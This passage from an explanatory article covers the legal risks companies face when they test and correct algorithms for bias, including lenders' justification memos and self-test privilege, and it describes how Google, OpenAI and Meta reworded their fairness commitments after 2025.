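The methods with the least legal risk mostly work where nothing scarce is being allocated, as with a chatbot's answers. When companies ration interviews or places on the first page of results, a correction that changes the outcome for many people is also easier to challenge legally. Lenders are in between, because approving one more borrower need not mean rejecting another.

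### Records that help both sides

Lenders keep the most thorough records. When a model shows a disparity, the fair-lending team often writes a business justification memo for examiners. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that the memo lists the variables, the model's performance, the test results, and any alternatives the lender found and why it rejected them.

If the lender had good reasons for rejecting the alternatives, that memo is an excellent defence, because it shows that the lender considered them and that they would have lost real money. A memo with bad reasons helps the plaintiff. For example, an internal memo describing Model 2 would have been valuable evidence for someone suing over Upstart's old model. A memo about an alternative the lender did adopt can also be used against the lender, because it records that the lender changed its model after looking at race.

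If a developer keeps the original model, the developer's expert can use it to show that the correction improved predictions, but the other side's expert can also use it to identify who fared worse under the correction.

Companies can face legal risk whether or not they test their models for bias. Massachusetts' case against the student lender Earnest included an allegation that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact, according to the National Law Review. But a lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing when no law requires it can add to a company's legal risk. The risk of not testing comes mostly from regulators and the people a biased model rejects, and the risk of testing from anyone who can get hold of the results.

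Credit law's main regulation keeps some "self-tests" confidential if the lender corrects the problems it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending in invented applicants, but not analysis of existing loan files. A swap test might qualify, but the justification memo probably wouldn't. Title VII has no such rule, so employers have to rely on legal privilege, as Workday did.

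At least one company has followed legal advice to run its bias tests through lawyers. Other advice remains largely theoretical. In Partnership on AI's *From Affirmative Action to Affirmative Algorithms*, Xiang and Ho propose that organisations match the correction to their own measured discrimination, but none of the companies described here appears to have published such a calculation. pymetrics and Meta instead worked towards fixed numbers, and many lenders asked how much accuracy they were willing to lose.

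### What companies have withdrawn or renamed since 2025

Several companies have changed how they talk about fairness. In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles, replacing a separate principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias with a mention of avoiding unfair bias at the end of a sentence about testing and safeguards. The same month, OpenAI replaced a web page about its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion with one called "Building dynamic teams". Meta ended its diversity programmes in January 2025 and said it would instead teach practices that "mitigate bias for all".

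Some of these changes concern staff rather than products, and engineers may still run the same tests under a new name. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to publish results on social stereotypes for new models in 2025. But companies now often use "bias" to mean political bias. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it described the bias problem as chatbots leaning left. In August it settled a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its chatbot, and made him an adviser on political bias.

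On January 14, 2025, four days after news of the diversity cuts, Meta nonetheless extended its targeting limits for housing and job ads to ads for financial products. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, advertisers in all three fields still had to declare their ads and accept those limits in July 2026.
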